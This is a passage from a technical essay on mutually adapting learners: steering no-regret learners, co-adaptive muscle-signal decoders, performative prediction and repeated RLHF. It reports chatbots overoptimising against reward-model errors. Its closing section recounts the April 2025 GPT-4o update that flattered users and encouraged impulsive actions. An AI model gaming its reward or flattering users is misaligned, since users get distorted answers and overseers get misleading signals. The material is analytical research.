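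Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the highest total score so far. The planner plays A for 100 rounds. The learner settles on X, which scores 10, while Y would have scored −100 and Z 0. Then the planner switches to B. X's total falls below zero after ten rounds, but Y's takes 100 rounds to get back to zero. In the meantime the learner chooses Z, and the planner collects 2 points a round for about 90 rounds. Over all 200 rounds, the planner averages about 0.9 points a round.

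The learner has no regret in the usual sense, because it finishes with about 0 points and no single action would have done better over the whole game. But in the 90 rounds when it chose Z, it would have earned 90 points by choosing Y. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing, for each action, what the learner earned in the rounds when it chose that action with what another action would have earned in those same rounds.

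Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can't beat the Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), this property is also necessary to stop a planner from gaining by manipulation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that this protection can take effect very slowly, and notes that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. The protection still allows the planner to earn up to the Stackelberg payoff, which may leave the learner with a poor outcome.

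Another common learning rule, UCB1, favours options it has rarely tried, because they might be better than they look. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a leader can first distort the record this learner relies on, then change its own strategy. The main result assumes that the leader knows both sides' payoffs and can see the learner's running averages and counts. That is plausible when someone is attacking a published algorithm, but a person has no such record for a machine to read.

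Planning is also difficult. Deng and colleagues described the best plan as the solution to a control problem, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that they gave no generally efficient way to find it. A planner who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may be unable to get even the leader's payoff. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that no single strategy can secure that payoff against every no-regret learner, even if the planner knows that the learner's payoffs are one of two possibilities. A planner can secure it against some narrower classes of learner.

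A follower with foresight can sometimes make the leader's learning useless. Suppose a seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to value an item at any amount from 0 to 1 dollar. The best single price is 50 cents. If the same buyer returns every week, the seller could learn from each purchase and raise the price, so a patient buyer who foresees this can refuse a price they would otherwise accept. Against such a buyer, no policy of changing prices earns the seller more than charging 50 cents every time.

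Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that this pricing result is an exception. They studied repeated games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which the follower knows its own type and plans ahead. As the number of possible types grows, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1. This requires the leader to commit to its policy in advance, including how it will use what it learns. Foresight therefore helps a follower most when the two sides' interests conflict as directly as they do over a price.

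### How far the laboratory games generalise

In both the bar-shortening experiments and Isa and colleagues' game, the researchers decided what people should care about and displayed it continuously. They could calculate the equilibria in advance because they had written the costs. Outside the laboratory, people care about several things at once, including effort, and may not notice small changes in any of them. The experiments show that people can find the best response to a simple cost when they get immediate feedback, but not that a designer could predict where people with their own costs would settle.

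The task was also undemanding, with a median mental demand rating of −5 on a scale from −10 to 10 across 120 participants. One person in the first experiment wrote that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still". All of these studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Washington.

The penalty in Braun and colleagues' games was physical effort, which is closer to something people naturally try to avoid, and pairs still mostly reached Nash outcomes. But these games didn't test whether a machine's speed determines who leads, and neither did the wrist-robot experiments in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* or the Stag Hunt experiment in *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making*.

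The steering method may transfer to other settings more easily than the equilibrium predictions. The machine in the third experiment needed only its own cost function, a rule it could vary, and a person who adapted before the next comparison. Many online services have all three, although they would need more data if people's responses were noisier or changed for other reasons. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may need limits when their goals conflict with people's.

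The lead that people gained from a fast machine may transfer less well, because it depends on the machine adapting before the person judges the result. Someone who tries a new way of writing prompts usually judges it within seconds, long before a company could retrain the model. Even instant retraining wouldn't give one person the lead if the model learned from millions of users, because that person's behaviour would barely affect it. A prosthesis or typing assistant that adapts to a single user could give that person the lead if it adapts quickly enough for them to notice the difference.

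## Experiments with adaptive brain and muscle interfaces

Interfaces that decode brain or muscle signals are the best-measured case of two learners adapting to each other. The person and the decoder both adapt toward the same goal, such as keeping a cursor on a target. Researchers know the decoder's weights exactly at every moment and choose how fast those weights change. They also record the person's signals and use them to estimate how the person's behaviour changes, but these estimates are harder to interpret than they seem.

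### Two linear learners

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) models the person and the machine as two linear systems. The person multiplies the target's position by one set of weights to produce signals, and the machine multiplies those signals by another set to produce a cursor position. Both adjust their weights to reduce the same loss, the squared distance between cursor and target. Neither has direct access to the other's weights, so each estimates them from the data as it arrives, and the estimate can lag when the other's weights change quickly.

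At some settings, simulated pairs stalled or fell out of step. To see how a pair can stall, suppose the cursor's position is the product of two numbers, the strength of the person's muscle contraction and the decoder's weight. If the target is at 1, the contraction is 0.5 and the weight is −0.5, the cursor moves the wrong way, to −0.25. The person then contracts less and the decoder's weight shrinks, because both changes bring the cursor closer to the target. At a learning rate of 0.1, both numbers fall to 0.375 in size after one round and keep falling towards zero. At zero, changing either number alone would not move the cursor, so neither party adjusts. Any small difference in size between the numbers will eventually get the pair moving again, but near zero it grows by only 20% a round at this learning rate, and by 2% at a rate of 0.01.

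Müller and colleagues also found that the simulated pairs converged quickly over a broad range of moderate machine adaptation rates, largely regardless of how the person learned. An engineer could therefore choose a workable rate without first measuring the user's rate. The researchers tested this with people who used a mouse to follow a target in one dimension while the software distorted the cursor's movement and adapted to them. Moderate rates again gave the best performance and behavioural ratings.

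### Adding a cost for effort

The muscle-cursor study, which Madduri's team published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, gave each party a cost for effort as well as for error. At each update, the software looked for the decoder D that minimised this cost over the last 20 seconds:

‖Du − (target − cursor)/Δt‖² + λ‖D‖²

Here u stands for the 64 muscle signals and Δt for the time between screen updates. The first term compares the decoder's cursor velocity with the velocity that would take the cursor straight to the target. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty λ. Madduri calls this the decoder's effort, and the person's objective function has a matching penalty.

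Without these penalties, any two numbers whose product is 1 would put the cursor on the target in the one-number model, so the pair could drift from 1 and 1 to, say, ½ for the person and 2 for the decoder. Tracking would be just as good, but the interface would be more sensitive. If only the person is adapting, their learning rate has to stay below 1 when the decoder's number is 1, and below ¼ when it is 2, because each change in contraction moves the cursor twice as far.

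With penalties, the pair has a definite point at which to settle. If the person's penalty is p and the decoder's is d, setting both slopes to zero shows that the cursor stops short of the target by √(pd) and that the person's number divided by the decoder's is √(d/p). The product of the penalties therefore determines accuracy, and their ratio determines how the effort is divided. If both penalties are 0.01, the cursor stops 1% short and the two numbers are equal. Raising the decoder's penalty to 0.1 makes the cursor stop about 3% short, raises the person's number by about three-quarters and nearly halves the decoder's. If the product of the penalties is above 1, the penalties outweigh the benefit of tracking, and the only fixed point is where both numbers are zero.

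Madduri's simulations agree with this calculation. With ten signals and both penalties at 0.25, the cursor settled at 75% of the target's position.

### Larger updates made tracking worse

Each of the 14 participants completed 16 five-minute trials, two for each combination of update size, penalty and starting decoder. At each update, the "fast" decoder moved 75% of the way to the latest best fit and the "slow" decoder moved 25%. Both updated equally often, about every 18 seconds in practice.

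People's tracking improved during the trials, especially with the slow decoder (P = 0.0001). Neither the penalty (P = 0.33) nor the starting decoder (P = 0.67) detectably affected the improvement. In pilot tests, steps of 50% worked about as well as steps of 25%, and only steps of 75% caused problems. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that a range of machine rates works, although Madduri didn't report testing a rate low enough to show the lower end of that range.

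The slow decoder did better even though it kept more of the random weights that every trial started with. After the three updates in the first minute, those weights still made up 42% of a slow decoder, compared with less than 2% of a fast one.

The result only loosely matches the stability theory, which predicts that some rates are too fast but not that 75% is one of them. In the one-number model, even when the two parties interfere with each other as strongly as possible, a pair with this decoder settles unless the person corrects more than 125% of their own gap at each update.

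A simpler explanation is that each fit was noisy. Twenty seconds of muscle activity includes random fluctuations and moments when the person tried harder or gave up, and a decoder that takes larger steps passes more of this noise on to the user. If the errors in successive fits are independent, steps of 75% produce about four times as much variance in the decoder as steps of 25%. Madduri also suggests that slow updates may have helped by smoothing out this noise. One way to test this would be to fit each update to more data while keeping the steps at 75%.

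*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compared decoders that adapt to a person only once, before use, with decoders trained on hundreds of other people. Calibration made the decoders more accurate on recorded data, but this advantage didn't carry over directly to live control. One possible reason is that a calibration session captures a few minutes of behaviour in a single posture, and the person behaves differently once the device starts responding.

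Slow updates are not always best. Madduri notes that many of the most successful decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly, and suggests that their users, who are usually more experienced, may learn at a different rate. The same person can also learn at very different rates. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn write in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2023) that the brain can counteract a rotated decoder within tens to hundreds of trials, but needs several days if the new decoder requires activity patterns its neurons don't already produce. A decoder that updates slowly compared with the first kind of learning could be far too fast for the second.

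The muscle-cursor experiment lasted a single session, so it mostly tested quick learning. Even so, people retained something from one trial to the next. They tracked better in the second half of the session than in the first, although both halves used the same decoder settings and the decoder was reset to one of the same two sets of random weights before every trial.

### People made up for a weaker decoder

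The higher penalty was ten times the lower one. As the model predicts, it produced smaller decoder weights, and people appeared to respond more strongly to compensate. Their tracking improved by about the same amount in both conditions.

Participants did not compensate completely, so the cursor moved faster on average with the lower penalty, when the same contraction had more effect. Some relaxed and kept the cursor at a similar speed, some kept contracting as before and let it go faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri suggests these were personal preferences. The sorting was done by eye on only 14 people, but the difference in speed was clear (P < 0.001). The model can't explain this difference because neither party's cost function includes a preference about speed.

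The decoder's starting weights affected people's final muscle strategies less than the one-number model predicts. That model has two mirror-image fixed points. Both numbers are positive in one and negative in the other, where the person contracts in the opposite way and the decoder reverses the result. A decoder that starts with negative weights should therefore lead people to reverse their muscle strategy. Half of the trials started with positive weights and half with negative ones, but people's final strategies differed only slightly between the two. According to Madduri, this is probably because people already had preferred ways of using their muscles.

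### Was it the person who changed?

To estimate a participant's strategy, Madduri fitted the 64 muscle signals in each 20-second window as a weighted sum of the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in position and velocity. These weights changed less over a trial when the decoder was fast (P < 0.001), which Madduri took as a sign that the decoder may have changed too quickly for people to match.

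Waggoner objects that the fitted weights depend on the errors a person faces as well as on the person's strategy. Suppose someone contracts a muscle by one unit per millimetre of error up to 5 millimetres, and no harder beyond that. A straight-line fit gives a response of 0.5 units per millimetre if the errors are all 10 millimetres to either side, and 1 unit per millimetre if they are all 4 millimetres. The strategy seems twice as strong in the second case, although the person follows the same rule in both.

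This could produce the pattern that Madduri reports. Errors fell further in trials with a slow decoder, so a person who never changed could appear to change more in those trials. The data don't show that this happened, but the fitted weights alone can't rule it out.

Waggoner's formal proof concerns the opposite mistake, in which a changing person appears constant. That mistake seems less worrying in practice, since the changes would have to cancel out in window after window.

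The fit has another problem, which Waggoner doesn't discuss. The cursor's velocity is the target's velocity minus the velocity error, and the decoder calculates the cursor's velocity from the same muscle signals that the fit is supposed to explain. If the recorded velocity is exactly the decoder's output, multiplying the fitted weights by the decoder must give 1 for the target's velocity and −1 for the velocity error, whatever the person does. Madduri treats a value of 1 for the target's velocity as a sign of accurate tracking, and a negative value for the velocity error as a sign of stability. Pairs with a slow decoder came closer to these ideals.

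This identity must have failed in the real data, because the fitted weights explained only about 75% of the variance in the cursor's velocity. Whatever caused the failure may therefore explain part of the difference between fast and slow decoders. One possible cause is time the cursor spent stuck at the edge of the screen, where its movement no longer matches the decoder's output.

Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings affected how the pair behaved together. The objection applies to conclusions about the person alone:

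| Finding | Evidence | Does Waggoner's objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking improved more with a slow decoder | Distance between cursor and target | No |
| People tracked better later in the session | Distance between cursor and target | No |
| A higher penalty made the decoder's weights smaller | The weights themselves | No |
| Muscle activity for a given direction changed during trials | Recorded muscle signals | Partly, because the errors people faced also changed |
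| People's strategies changed less with a fast decoder | Fitted weights | Yes |
| People worked harder when the decoder was weaker | Fitted weights | Yes |
| The starting decoder slightly affected people's final strategies | Fitted weights | Yes |
| People minimise error plus effort, as the model assumes | Agreement with the findings above | Yes |

An engineer who only wants a working cursor can choose a decoder that adapts slowly without resolving these questions. A therapist who wants to change how a patient uses a weak muscle needs to know what the patient is doing, and good tracking isn't enough evidence of that. The problem may be worse in interfaces that turn brain activity into speech. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) warns that when both sides adapt, it can become unclear what such a system is decoding.

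Waggoner recommends random changes to the decoder, which would help separate the person's learning from the decoder's. Another option is to choose a task in which researchers already know how people learn. *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* did this by combining muscle control with a disturbance for which earlier work had modelled human adaptation.

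In *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*, newer work from the same laboratory, Li (2026) had people use muscle signals to follow a target while making separate selections. Li concludes that the decoder's settings govern how fast users learn. That conclusion needs the same check if it depends on fitted user strategies.

### When the interface has no target to aim for

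All of these decoders require the user's intended target. Researchers supply it in experiments, but someone using a cursor at home doesn't specify each target in advance. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, modelled co-adaptation without this information.

A body-machine interface turns posture or movement into commands. It usually records more movements than it needs, so some of what the person does has no effect. In De Santis's model, a simulated person tends to repeat movements that produce a visible result. The interface gradually shifts towards the combinations of movements that the simulated person makes most, so that more of the movement has an effect.

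De Santis scores each movement by the share of its squared size that reaches the device. If a person moves two joints by 3 and 4 units and the cursor responds only to the first, the score is 3²/(3² + 4²), or 36%. The person could raise it to 100% by moving only the first joint. The interface could also raise it to 100% by responding to the combination of joint movements that the person already uses.

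The simulated person's learning rate is multiplied by this score, so they learn nothing from a movement that has no effect. De Santis cites a recommended range of 0.00001 to 0.1 per sample for the basic rate. At 50 samples a second, the person's memory fades over about half an hour at the lowest rate and in a fifth of a second at the highest.

In the simulations, users did better with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one. De Santis calls this empirical proof that mutual adaptation is superior, but the evidence comes from simulated users. De Santis checked that their behaviour was plausible by comparing it with data from an earlier experiment with people, *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*. The result also depends on which fixed interface is used for comparison. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel,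 Pianto and colleagues (2015) showed that, under their assumptions, the best fixed decoder does at least as well as an adaptive one.

De Santis found that removing the target from the model also creates a new failure, in which the simulated person is likely to learn to move only along a single line. All of the movement then reaches the cursor, so the score is perfect and further adaptation by either side can't improve it, but the cursor can no longer reach most of the screen. De Santis had to add a constraint on how the person's movements vary, to stand in for the variety that a real task would require.

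## Reward models retrained on the behaviour they produce

Unlike a decoder, which learns from one person's muscles, a reward model learns from the choices of many people, who can choose only among the answers that the current chatbot writes. Their choices therefore depend on the chatbot even if their tastes never change, as we assume for now.

Predictions are performative if acting on them changes the outcomes they describe. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define two kinds of good model for this situation:

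- A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own deployment produces gives the same model back.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all, when every model faces the data that its own deployment would produce.

### A bank that changes its borrowers

The two kinds of model can differ even in a simple case. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, apply an example from Perdomo and colleagues to loans. Each applicant has a feature x that is either +1 or −1. The bank predicts that the applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θx, where θ is the only number it can train. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, where μ is the feature's own effect on repayment and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The loss is the squared gap between the prediction and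 the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

The best fit to the data that a model θ produces is μ + εθ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a bank that starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining moves to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and approaches the stable model at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. If we include the model's effect on borrowers, its loss is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

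| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, x = +1 | Actual repayment, x = +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit before any deployment | 0.100 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions match outcomes on average, while the optimal model exaggerates. Exaggerating reduces the bank's loss because it pushes the two groups of borrowers further apart, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. It also lowers repayment among applicants with x = −1 from 35.7% to 32.5%. The model is optimal only in terms of the bank's loss, and it leaves some borrowers worse off.

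If a bank found the optimal model, θ = 0.25, retraining would move θ to 0.175 and then towards 0.143. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, just as a player at a Nash equilibrium treats the other player's action as fixed. The optimal model is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose, as Perdomo and colleagues show for borrowers who adapt strategically to a published rule.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They give conditions under which a developer can minimise the loss while accounting for the model's own effects on the data, and algorithms for doing so. This is difficult because the developer has to learn how the data would change in response to models it hasn't deployed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one round of retraining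 is enough to check whether a model is stable, but checking that it is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data each would produce.

The bank could reduce its loss further by dishonestly showing people one model and using another, a practice that Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study. Suppose the bank publishes a model with θ = 0.5, which predicts that one group is certain to repay and the other is certain to default. If borrowers respond to this model while the bank makes its decisions with θ = 0.25, the bank's loss falls to 0.188.

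### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data are insensitive enough to the model. Three numbers determine how insensitive they must be:

- ε is the most the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least average movement that would turn one into the other.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit.
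- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. With curvature γ, the best model then moves by at most εβ/γ. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, or equivalently if ε is below γ/β. Like the small-gain condition engineers use for feedback loops, this test is cautious because it relies on worst-case bounds. In the loan example, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, and each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by 0.3.

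The theory also limits how far apart the stable and optimal models can be, but the limit can be loose. In the loan example, with θ between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.6, while the actual gap is 0.107.

Retraining may never settle if people react abruptly. Suppose an app predicts whether a shortcut will be jammed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is at least 0.5, drivers avoid the shortcut and it stays clear. Otherwise they all take it and it jams. When the app predicts 1, the road stays clear, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The road then jams, and retraining changes the prediction back to 1. The prediction alternates forever and is as wrong as possible every time. No stable prediction exists, although a prediction of 0.5 would cut the squared error from 1 to 0.25.

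A lower learning rate helps here. If the app moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome at each update, its prediction eventually moves back and forth between 0.45 and 0.55, and its squared error stays at about 0.3 or less.

Abrupt reactions are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, a doctor may treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 10%. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing at random among several models. If the app predicts 0.49 half the time and 0.51 otherwise, the road jams half the time. The average squared error is 0.260, and any single prediction would have scored at least 0.25 on the same record of jams. The mixture is therefore within about 0.01 of being stable, and predictions closer to 0.5 would reduce that gap.

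Their method finds such a mixture however strongly or abruptly people react, provided that the loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys. They designed it for organisations that have plenty of data but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments it needs grows roughly in proportion to d × log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas earlier methods required several times as many. Farina and Perdomo also proved that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

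If the data satisfy the original sensitivity condition, averaging the parameters of the models in a mixture produced by this method gives a single stable model. This wouldn't work for the shortcut, where the average prediction of 0.5 leaves the road clear and retraining moves the prediction to 0. The method also isn't feasible for chatbots, which have billions of parameters and a loss that isn't convex. It suits something like a credit score with 20 adjustable weights.

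### Repeated rounds of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot against a reward model, becomes a performative loop when developers repeat it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models. The chatbot had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the simulated judge had 7 billion. In each round, they used comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the chatbot for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every variant eight times with different random seeds.

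The experiment tested for overoptimisation, in which a chatbot exploits a reward model's mistakes and gets high scores for answers that the judge dislikes. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero for chatbots that had moved far from their starting point. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

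Two choices mattered most. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the chatbot from its original version in every round was also safest. When each round instead continued from the latest chatbot and used a sample of the comparisons, the chatbot overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A restart discards any bad behaviour the chatbot learned from the last reward model. It also brings the process closer to the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, in which the data depend only on the latest model.

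Even with restarts, the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wolf and colleagues explain that a small change in a reward model can greatly change the chatbot that scores best on it, so the data are generally too sensitive to changes in the reward model. How sensitive they are depends partly on the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting version. In theory, the best chatbot multiplies the starting version's odds of one answer over another by exp(score lead / penalty weight). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one leads by 0.01. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot gives the leading answer 52.5% of the time. With the weight of 0.0001 used in these experiments, it would give that answer practically always, and a tiny error in the scores could reverse the choice. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a weak penalty still makes the loop more sensitive.

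A loop can converge without meeting the condition, and these runs mostly improved from round to round. But four rounds are too few to show whether the reward model had stabilised. The judge also made the task easier than it would be with people, because it gave every answer a single score and so could never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Preferences that go in circles

A group's preferences can be circular even if each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

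No set of scores can represent preferences that form a cycle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B and of B with C will score A highest, and the Bradley–Terry rule will then predict that 80% of users prefer A to C, when only a third do. Training on a different two pairs would have made B or C score highest instead.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out what happens when developers keep retraining on such preferences. They studied identity preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. At each round:

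new probability of an answer ∝ its probability in a reference model × exp(k × its win rate)

The win rate is the chance that a user prefers this answer to one drawn from the sampling pool, and k sets the strength of the update. Developers choose what share s of the pool, from 0 to 1, comes from the current chatbot, and the rest comes from a fixed source. They also choose the reference, which can be a fixed model (r = 0), the current chatbot (r = 1) or a blend of the two.

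If the chatbot gives A a little too often, C wins more comparisons, because most users prefer it to A. The next chatbot therefore favours C, which gives B the advantage, and so on. Giving all three answers equally often is a fixed point, but it is unstable if r² + (ks)²a²/3 is above 1, where a is how far each majority exceeds one half. In this example a is 1/6. The square root of the same expression is the factor by which a small imbalance grows or shrinks each round. With k = 8:

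| Reference, r | Share sampled from current chatbot, s | Factor per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.77 | Settles |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.18 | Oscillates |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.98 | Settles slowly |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.07 | Oscillates |

In the second row, the swings grow until they level off, and the chatbot's favourite answer then completes a cycle about every 13 or 14 rounds. The mathematics is the same as in the prediction game, where the eigenvalues were complex and the players circled. Taking less of the sample from the current chatbot, making smaller updates or keeping the reference closer to a fixed model can all stop the oscillation. But if the reference is always the current chatbot, taking less of the sample from it or making smaller updates only slows the oscillation, unless s or k is zero.

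If most of the answers come from an old model instead of the current chatbot, the loop may be steadier but the feedback less relevant. Using a fixed reference avoids this tradeoff and resembles the restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

A fixed reference also helps when preferences are not circular. Suppose there are two answers and 60% of users prefer the first. With k = 4 and a fixed reference that gives each answer equally often, the chatbot settles at giving the first answer 60% of the time. With r = 0.9 it settles at 98%, and with r = 1 it approaches 100%. Chen and colleagues call this collapse. Without anyone intending it, the 40% of users who prefer the second answer almost never see it.

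To test the theory on real data, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a probability of preference. This gave 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences and 4,924 with a consistent order. In simulations, higher values of r and ks led to larger oscillations in the circular sets and more collapse in the consistent ones. The random choice of qualities partly caused the cycles, so 118 out of 5,042 is weak evidence of how often real users have circular preferences. The researchers simulated only the probabilities of the four answers and did not retrain a language model.

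### A second answer that responds to the first

If preferences are circular, there is no best answer for a chatbot to learn, so researchers have proposed other goals. One, used in Nash learning from human feedback, is a chatbot that wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative. In the example above, that chatbot would give A, B and C equally often.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for such methods. Some methods guarantee only that the average of all the chatbots produced during training approaches the Nash solution, while others guarantee that the last chatbot does. The difference matters because a company normally releases the last chatbot, which could keep circling the solution while the average converges to it.

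*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) splits the task between a leader, which writes an answer, and a follower, which reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. When preferences are circular, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The leader chooses the answer that does best against the follower's reply. If the three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users, A gets 40% of the votes against C, B gets 35% against A, and C gets 25% against B, so the leader chooses A. The Nash solution would still be random, with A at 50%, B at 20% and C at 30%.

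The follower is most useful when someone asks for another try. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the leader picks at random and a user's favourite is A. With the Nash chatbot, the user has a 56% chance of seeing A within two tries and 70% within three. With a leader and follower, the chances are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves to the next answer in the cycle on each new try.

In the experiments, one language model with half a billion parameters played both roles, using different prompts. In the best setting, the follower's learning rate was five times the leader's, a deliberate choice because relative learning speed affects which player leads. A preference model trained on human ratings rated the follower's answers above those of a standard reward-model method 66% of the time, and above those of a Nash method 59% of the time. The leader's first answers only tied with the Nash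 method's, so the advantage came from the second attempt, which takes extra computation. No people judged the answers.

In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower was less accurate than the leader at following precise instructions (62% against 72%). The training method also has only the weaker guarantee, which applies to the average over training. It learns from fixed preferences, so neither the leader nor the follower accounts for how real users might respond to the chatbot over time.

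### What strong feedback leaves behind

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers models with limited influence on their data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that when the influence is strong, retraining tends to find whatever part of people's behaviour doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose the clicks a video gets are 0.1 × its quality + 0.9 × the model's current prediction, because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. One video has a quality of 1 and the model initially predicts 0 for it. Another has a quality of 0.5 and an initial prediction of 1. Although the predictions influence the clicks, repeated retraining eventually brings them to the correct values of 1 and 0.5. Each retraining shrinks the errors by 10%, so the predictions are still 0.1 and 0.95 after the first, and the better video moves ahead only after the eleventh. A platform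 that retrains monthly would show people the worse video more prominently for most of a year.

If the feedback is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a feedback of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the predictions settle at a third of each video's quality, so they are wrong but still rank the videos correctly. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also preserves the ranking, however strong the feedback is.

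This reassuring result depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. In Hardt's formulas, each prediction settles at the steady part of the clicks divided by (1 − feedback). If the better video has a steady part of 0.1 and a feedback of 0.5, its prediction settles at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the worse one has a steady part of only 0.05 but a feedback of 0.9, perhaps because people click on its thumbnail whenever they see it, its prediction settles at 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, and it stays on top permanently.

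Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback without waiting for the model to settle. In the loan example, the first two retrainings moved θ by 0.1 and then by 0.03. The ratio of the second step to the first is 0.3, which is ε, so the bank could calculate the stable model directly as 0.1/(1 − 0.3). If the bank knew that the repayment formula was right, it could also calculate the optimum from the same two numbers. Noisy data or a change in the economy between the two rounds would spoil the estimate.

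The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on text from earlier versions. If each round uses 10% new human text and 90% text from the latest model, the distance from human text shrinks by 10% a round. If developers instead add both kinds of text to a pool and never discard anything, halving the distance eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Wolf and colleagues' finding that old data helped is consistent with this. Their old answers also came from chatbots, but the judge had labelled every pair, so the old labels remained correct. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it leaves out the loss of rare expressions when a model learns from a limited sample of its own text.

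A stable signal is not necessarily a good one. If users reliably reward answers that agree with them, the retrained reward model will learn to favour agreement just as it learns to favour quality.

### The over-flattering update of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

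OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes involved memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

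OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial's weakness was that it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model that pleases people can therefore do well in both training and the trial. If the loss counts only people's immediate approval, such a model could even be performatively stable and optimal. Retraining more carefully on the same ratings wouldn't fix this. The testers who noticed the problem were judging the model by a different standard.

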